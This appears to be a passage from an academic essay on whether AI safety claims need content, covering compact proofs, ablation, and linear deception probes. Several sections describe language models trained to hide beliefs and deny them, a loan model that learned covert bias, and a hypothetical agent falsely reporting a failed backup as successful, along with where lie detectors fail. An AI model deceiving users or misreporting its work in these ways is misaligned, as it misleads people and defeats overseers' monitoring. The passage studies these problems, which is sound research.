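Even when a proof makes no reference to meaning, someone has to decide which inputs and outputs it should cover. In the sentence-classification problems, meaning guides this decision. One of the datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, which matters because European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. Researchers rewrote each question in ways meant to preserve its meaning, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all these lists. The verifier then had to determine whether the network classified every point in the box correctly.

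The verifier uses the box only as a set of numerical limits, but the box is relevant to safety only if the rewritten questions have the same meaning as the originals. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 refutations in the table may not all be sentences that would fool the classifier. A proof also wouldn't cover a paraphrase that falls outside the box.

Sometimes nobody can write down the property that matters. In another set of problems, a network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, but no simple inequality over pixels can define what counts as a picture of a car ten metres away. The designers attached a second network that estimates the distance from the picture, and asked verifiers to prove that its estimate stays close to the request. A successful proof shows that the two networks agree, which can be true even when the picture is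 wrong, because both networks may make the same mistake about cars.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowing how a network works can make a proof about its behaviour much shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Because there were only about 16.8 million possible inputs, they could measure a model's accuracy exactly by running it on all of them.

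They also examined how the models worked. Each model has one attention head, a part that takes information from the different positions in the input and gives some positions more weight than others. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies whatever gets the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used these facts to write proofs that check far fewer cases:

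| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check attention and copying separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses much more because the explanation isn't exactly true. The weights also contain small irregularities that look like noise, and unless we know how these combine, a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors build up quickly from one part of a model to the next, which makes the method hard to apply to larger models.

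Later researchers used the length and strength of such proofs to judge explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared rival accounts of networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of reordering five objects. Its account gave shorter proofs of stronger guarantees than earlier accounts did. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that people still write them by hand. The paper suggests deriving them from an extra network trained to find patterns shared across a model's layers.

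These proofs don't depend on what the tokens mean. If the token for each number *n* stands for 63 − *n* instead, in both the inputs and the output, the same model finds the smallest of four numbers rather than the largest, and every step of the arithmetic stays the same. With only the numbers 0 and 1 and two inputs, this reinterpretation would turn OR into AND, since OR gives the larger of its inputs and AND gives the smaller. Gross and colleagues don't discuss this reinterpretation, but it follows from what they prove.

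### Removing a part

Intervention claims describe how a network's behaviour changes when someone changes one of its parts. Ablation means removing a part, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average value. For example, Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, which supports their view that order hardly matters.

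A recent experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much such a result depends on the inputs. They trained a 1,218-parameter transformer to perfect accuracy on a task that involves spotting a repeated token, and compared two of its attention heads. Removing either head did not reduce accuracy, which makes them look interchangeable.

Zhang and colleagues then made small changes to the inputs, chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible. Under the largest changes, one head shifted its attention in 18.3% of cases and the other in 5.0%. The model that kept the more responsive head still got everything right, while the model that kept the steadier one fell to 90% accuracy, apparently because the task requires attention to follow the repeated token.

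Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times and compared two rules for choosing which head to remove. Removing the steadier head left an average accuracy of 84.5% under the largest changes. A standard rule, which removes the head whose inputs have less effect on the model's errors, left 78.5%. The two rules selected different heads in eight runs, and those runs account for the whole difference. The model is very small, and they don't claim that the result carries over to large ones. But it shows that the claim "removing this head changes nothing" can be true for ordinary inputs and false for slightly altered ones.

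A complete intervention claim therefore has to specify the part of the network being replaced, what replaces it, the inputs and the measure of behaviour. We can specify all four without saying what the part represents. If the measure is how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, someone has to understand the answers to score them, but they are judging the output.

Naming parts by what they seem to detect can hide differences between them. Earlier researchers called two heads in GPT-2 "duplicate-token heads" because they attend to the first occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences and confirmed the description for unaltered inputs, more strongly for one head than for the other. When they allowed tiny changes to the inputs, they could certify that the most-attended position stayed the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for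 the other.

Ablation also does not show what a part does, as Hu and colleagues illustrate with songbirds. If researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions that produce the song, so the first result alone would make the silenced region look more essential than it is. This problem matters to a safety engineer who wants to say which step of an algorithm a part carries out, but not to one who only wants to know what will happen if she removes it.

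### From interventions to algorithms

On Geiger and colleagues' account, an algorithm claim consists of a mapping between the algorithm's steps and parts of the network, and many intervention claims. If intervention claims don't require content inside the network, the algorithm claim doesn't either, unless we need content to choose the mapping.

Choosing the mapping is the harder problem, because without limits on mappings, every algorithm for a task fits a network that performs it. Compact proofs may offer another way to limit the choice. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed level of performance. An explanation that is false of the weights should give a weak guarantee or save little work. A mapping that scrambles a whole layer to find the algorithm's steps would probably make the proof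 longer, and the proof could then take more work than running the model on every input. This use of compact proofs against contrived mappings is an inference from the method, and nobody has shown that it always leaves a single algorithm. Two explanations could give equally short proofs of the same guarantee.

Researchers can also try to prove that a simpler network behaves like all or part of a larger one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the whole model throughout a continuous region of inputs. In language models, researchers often explain a layer by training a stand-in for it, such as a sparse autoencoder, whose features are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff call the stand-in faithful if, for every state in a certain region, each of its outputs differs from the layer's by at most a small amount,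 δ. This definition is numerical and doesn't depend on what any feature represents.

Existing stand-ins do badly by this standard. Ladner and Althoff found substantial gaps in every layer of GPT-2, with larger gaps in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut the provable gap by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee only that two or three of its 20 most active features would remain in the top 20 when words were replaced with synonyms. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of paraphrases that replaced a single word.

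Their example of the danger is a safety auditor who reads the features' labels. A request about growing a pathogen activates features whose labels concern pathogens, and the auditor blocks it. When the request is reworded slightly, the most active features have labels about workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through. A small δ would show that the stand-in computes nearly the same numbers as the model, but not that the label "pathogen" is right, because the label is a claim about what the feature represents.

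## Safety claims about deception, belief and goals

Some of the claims that matter most to safety are about what a model represents, believes or wants, such as "this model has no internal state that represents deceiving the user". Of the four kinds of safety claim, these representation claims are the hardest to restate without referring to content, because the usual definitions of lying and deception already refer to it. Researchers generally say that a model lies if it asserts something it believes to be false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome.

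The example claim is also weaker than it seems, because it could be true of a dishonest model and false of an honest one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a model with a feature researchers labelled "sycophancy" can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, a model could deceive people without any state that represents deceiving them, while a model summarising a spy novel may represent deception without deceiving anyone. Researchers still look for states that represent deception, because a lie may not be detectable from the text.

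### How a linear probe works

Their usual tool is a linear probe. At each token, each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here the *h*s are activations and the *w*s are weights. Researchers collect examples of lies and honest answers, then find weights that give the lies higher scores.

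In a layer with only two activations, the averages might be (1, 3) over the honest answers and (4, 2) over the lies. One simple method subtracts the first pair from the second to get weights of 3 and −1. The average honest answer then scores 3 × 1 − 3 = 0 and the average lie scores 3 × 4 − 2 = 10, so we might set the threshold at 5. A new answer with activations (3, 2) scores 7, so the probe flags it.

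This arithmetic acquires content about lying only when someone decides which answers to label as lies, and the probe's weights will reflect anything that separates those answers from the rest. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann warned in 2023 that there was still no lie detector for language models. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found that some probes relied on negation, and that a probe can do worse than chance when the feature it relies on stops accompanying lies and starts accompanying true answers.

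### What deception probes respond to

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one of the best-known deception probes by pairing factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary answers, and reported that it detected 96% of the lies in a set of role-play scenarios. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although a response's score is the average across its tokens. After they corrected this, the probe detected 73.2% of the lies.

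Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested whether such probes work on other kinds of lie. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. When they prompted models to give false answers to trivia questions, the probe scored about 0.85. They also trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version has learned that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When she asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses feminine forms, which is some evidence that it holds the belief it denies.

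The probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52 on these models trained to lie. The accuracy of a newer probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A second language model that read the first one's written reasoning did best, at 0.82. This was partly because Cooney and colleagues had discarded the trained models' responses if the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The original probe also scored 0.5 when they merely instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, so training isn't the only reason it failed.

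von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what the probes detect instead of lies. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes could tell the true answers from the false ones, but they could have done so from the prompt alone. So von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the same role-play prompt.

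A further test set truth against obedience. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure is the chance that the probe ranks a true answer and a false one in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means that it always gets the order wrong:

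| How researchers trained the probe | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play stories (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
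| Facts, including cases where the prompt demands a wrong answer (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe seems to respond largely to whether the model is following instructions. The last one does much better because its training examples separate truth from obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to address that problem, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, but the role-play result is good evidence that the change helps. Other confusions probably remain, since on a newer model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test but only 0.171 with the same role-play prompt.

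Al Zami and colleagues also removed wording as a clue by taking 190 cases in which Llama 3.3 70B had given the same reply, "I do not know the answer." Other tests showed that it did know the answer in 78 of them. To separate these lies from the honest denials, they tried directions built by subtracting a model's average activations in honest roles from those in deceptive roles. Three such directions scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on the table's scale. But the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, so even random directions can separate them to some extent, and the best 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.733. One of the three role-based directions, built from roles that deny knowing things, had flagged 88% of the lies in the wider dataset, but also 95% of the honest denials.

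Al Zami and colleagues got a better result with a direction built without any lies. They built it by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, with the same scripted denial after each. This "knowledge" direction scored 0.793 on the 190 cases. It also beat nearly all random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. If it does track whether the model can answer a question, we could detect this kind of lie by combining it with the words of the reply, without finding a state that represents deceiving anyone.

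### When a state represents something

A probe that passes all these tests would show that a model's activations carry information about lying. Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that more is needed for representation. As Geiger and colleagues restate her three criteria, a state represents a property, in the context of some task, if:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
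- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong about the property.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn these into three procedures. A researcher tests for information by training a probe, and for use by removing the information and checking whether the model does worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher copies the activity from one run into another and checks whether the model now treats the second input as having a property that it lacks.

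A network trained on the board game Othello meets the first two criteria well. Chalmers describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read the position of the pieces from the network's activity. When they changed the activity from the pattern for a black piece on a square to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a board with a white piece there.

The second criterion matters because models often carry information they don't need. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode grammatical properties irrelevant to the task they were trained on. An intervention can also change behaviour and still leave it unclear what a state represents. Al Zami and colleagues added one of their deceptive-role directions to a model's activity while it answered questions about a fact it had reason to hide. The average disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20, but the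 answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may represent deception or may just produce a way of talking.

Misrepresentation is the hardest criterion to meet from causal structure alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with theories in which states represent things by carrying information about them, as smoke carries information about fire. In Fred Dretske's strict version of this idea, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so the information can't be false. A looser version requires only a correlation, which allows exceptions but doesn't determine which of them are errors.

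Suppose a state is active for every question that a model can answer, and also for one question about Peru that it can't. We could say that the state represents "I know this" and is wrong about Peru, or that it represents "I know this, or it is the question about Peru" and is never wrong. Only the second description fits the network's causal structure perfectly. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some descriptions to others that may be more accurate. One reason they give for such a preference is simplicity. Another is that a larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it.

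Copying activity between runs doesn't solve this problem. If we hold a match to a thermostat's sensor, the heating goes off in a cold room. We can't call that an error until we settle what the sensor represents. It is an error if the sensor represents the temperature of the room, but not if it represents the sensor's own temperature.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so we needn't require the possibility of error to call something a representation. It also objects that tying representations to a task makes claims about them less general. Dropping the criterion would make representations easier to find, but a safety researcher would still need a notion of error to distinguish a model that is mistaken from one that is lying.

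### Three ways to rewrite the claim

Egan, Piccinini and Shagrir would each have reason to rewrite the example claim, roughly as follows:

| View | "No internal state represents deceiving the user" becomes |
|---|---|
| Egan | Among the states we searched, none is reliably more active when the model contradicts its usual answers and also makes such contradictions more likely when we amplify it. ("Deception" is our label for a state that would do both.) |
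| Piccinini | No mechanism in the model has the function of replacing its usual answer with a different one. A separate claim is that no state in the model represents a user as being misled. |
| Shagrir | Given what the model's states represent, no part of the model computes whether an answer will mislead the user. |

Egan's version needs a limit on the search, because with a complicated enough formula a researcher can match patterns in a layer to almost anything, including whether an answer is a lie. She could restrict the search to weighted sums of activations and report which layers and inputs she covered.

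She also has to choose what the label covers. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther character's statements as lies if they contradict what the model says as a helpful assistant. They call this choice safety-motivated, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Someone studying whether actors mean what they say might label the same answers as honest, which would give the same probe a very different score. Egan's view would lead us to expect this, but it shows only that researchers choose how to label answers, not that the model's states have no content of their own.

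One of Piccinini's two claims can be true without the other. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, but penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have represented someone as being misled, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsh description. In either case, the same sort of mechanism could take in nationality and change the tone.

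It is unclear whether that mechanism has a function. Piccinini explains functions by contributions to the goals of organisms, and a mechanism for deceiving users may serve nobody's goals. His first claim would then be true for the wrong reason, since the mechanism could exist and work without having a function. Coelho Mollo's historical account fits this case better, because it can assign the mechanism a function on the grounds that training preserved it for its effect on reward.

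On Shagrir's version, we may not know what the model computes until we know what its states represent. Suppose a signal is low for true statements, medium for falsehoods spoken in a role, and high for falsehoods in the model's own voice. If we group medium with low, the signal separates lies from everything else, but if we group it with high, it separates falsehood from truth. An opponent would look at how later layers respond to the signal. If they respond the same way to medium and high, that is a reason to say the model uses the signal to detect falsehood, whether or not we count falsehoods spoken in a role as lies. If they respond differently to all three levels, we can describe all three.

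### The same network in a simulation

A network's states may be about different things in a simulation and in the world, even if its weights are the same. Suppose a company is testing a network that will manage its backups. In the simulation, the network receives a log that reads "backup failed" and writes to Dana, a character the testers invented, that the backup succeeded. After deployment, it receives the same text from a real server, and Dana is now a real employee. If the process involves no randomness, the activations and the message are the same in both cases, but only the second message misleads a person.

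Egan's causal claim is about activations and answers, so it is true of both runs or of neither. Although the surroundings differ, the tester can still use the label "deception" in the simulation because she wants to know what will happen after deployment. Piccinini's claim about the mechanism should also carry over, since the two runs share a history of design and training and receive the same text. His claim about content might not carry over, because the simulation had no backup and no Dana.

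For Shagrir, whether the network performs the same computation in the simulation and on the company's real servers depends on which of the things it represents count as the same and which as different. If each simulated thing stands in for one real thing, this pattern is the same in both settings, and so is the computation. But suppose the log can also read "partial". In the simulation this means that the backup has failed, while on the real servers it means that only temporary files are missing, which counts as a success. A signal with three levels, for "failed", "partial" and "succeeded", would then have its middle level grouped with failure in the simulation and with success on the real servers. As with visex and audex, Shagrir could say that the two runs perform different computations although nothing inside the network differs.

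This is a problem for a safety engineer because, if what the network computes changes on deployment, she can't simply carry over her conclusion about what it computed in the simulation, even though she can still predict every message. She does need to know what "partial" means to decide whether "the backup succeeded" is false, but that is a fact about the company's logs and the English language. Egan's and Piccinini's versions let her keep that fact separate from her description of the network.

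Chalmers offers the semantic side a partial answer to this problem. He accepts that a system's surroundings affect some of the content of its states, as the liquid around Putnam's creatures affects what their symbols mean. But he thinks mental states also have narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system, and that this may be enough for many purposes. Where necessary, an interpreter can use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Here the description might be "whoever reads messages sent to this address". A state that represents misleading that reader, whoever it is, could be the same in both runs.

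### Why safety might need content

Chalmers argues that researchers need what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Finding which concepts are active isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has this as its goal.

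Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Current probes are far from this. They usually test one proposition at a time, and researchers need to know when that proposition is true to train them. They work for states like belief, but he sees no obvious way to extend them to goals.

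Chalmers grants that someone could in principle predict everything a system does from its algorithm and surroundings. But he says that people might not be able to follow an explanation at that level, that it wouldn't show why the system acted as it did, and that it could miss patterns that a description in terms of goals would capture.

Those patterns help us predict what a model will do next. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape, and a dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe, and would stop if she thought the bluff had failed. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous models would be aware of their goals in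 many situations, and could therefore pursue a consistent strategy. Evidence that a model has a harmful goal is a reason to expect more harmful actions, while a single harmful action may be an accident.

"I do not know the answer" is a lie in 78 of Al Zami and colleagues' cases and honest in the other 112. The words are identical, so the difference must lie elsewhere, and it is most naturally described in terms of what the model knows.

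### Doing without beliefs

A deflationist can reply that researchers already replace belief with something they can measure. Von Klinski and colleagues put a model in the role of a helpful assistant with no reason to lie and ask it the same question five times. If it gives the same answer each time, they count that answer as its default belief and later answers that contradict it as lies. On this definition, lying is a relation between outputs to different prompts. The distinction between the dog and the poker player also rests on behavioural tests, such as whether the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical.

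Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The deflationist can be content with this. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has goal *G*". Cooney and colleagues think the strong hope is well out of reach but still worth pursuing.

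A weakness of the measurable definition is that a prompt may change what a model believes instead of making it lie. Smith and colleagues give examples that seem to work this way. Training raises the same problem. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still believe otherwise, have come to believe the claim, or have just learned to produce the sentence. In all three cases, its claim contradicts what it said before training, but it is lying only in the first.

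The deflationist can respond by running more tests, as Cooney and colleagues did with the French translations. Their two models that hide the user's gender acted on the hidden belief in 60% and 78% of new situations. Cooney and colleagues didn't expect 100%, because a good answer often doesn't require the belief. If all the tests agree, the deflationist thinks that saying the model has a belief adds nothing to the test results. If the tests conflict, there may be no fact about what the model believes, and Smith and colleagues allow that this may be true of current models.

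Chalmers is closer to this position than he first appears. He is willing to define generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. Someone who defined a model's beliefs and goals by their causes and effects could accept his thought log and still treat its entries as summaries of causal facts.

The two sides disagree more sharply about untested situations. If a model has the goal of misleading its users, we can expect it to adapt when its usual method fails, perhaps in ways that nobody has listed. A causal claim about a fixed set of prompts doesn't support that prediction. The deflationist can widen the claim to say that the model will produce whatever answer is likely to mislead the user in any situation of a certain kind. She has to mention users' resulting beliefs when she describes those situations, but she still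 hasn't said that any state inside the network represents those beliefs.
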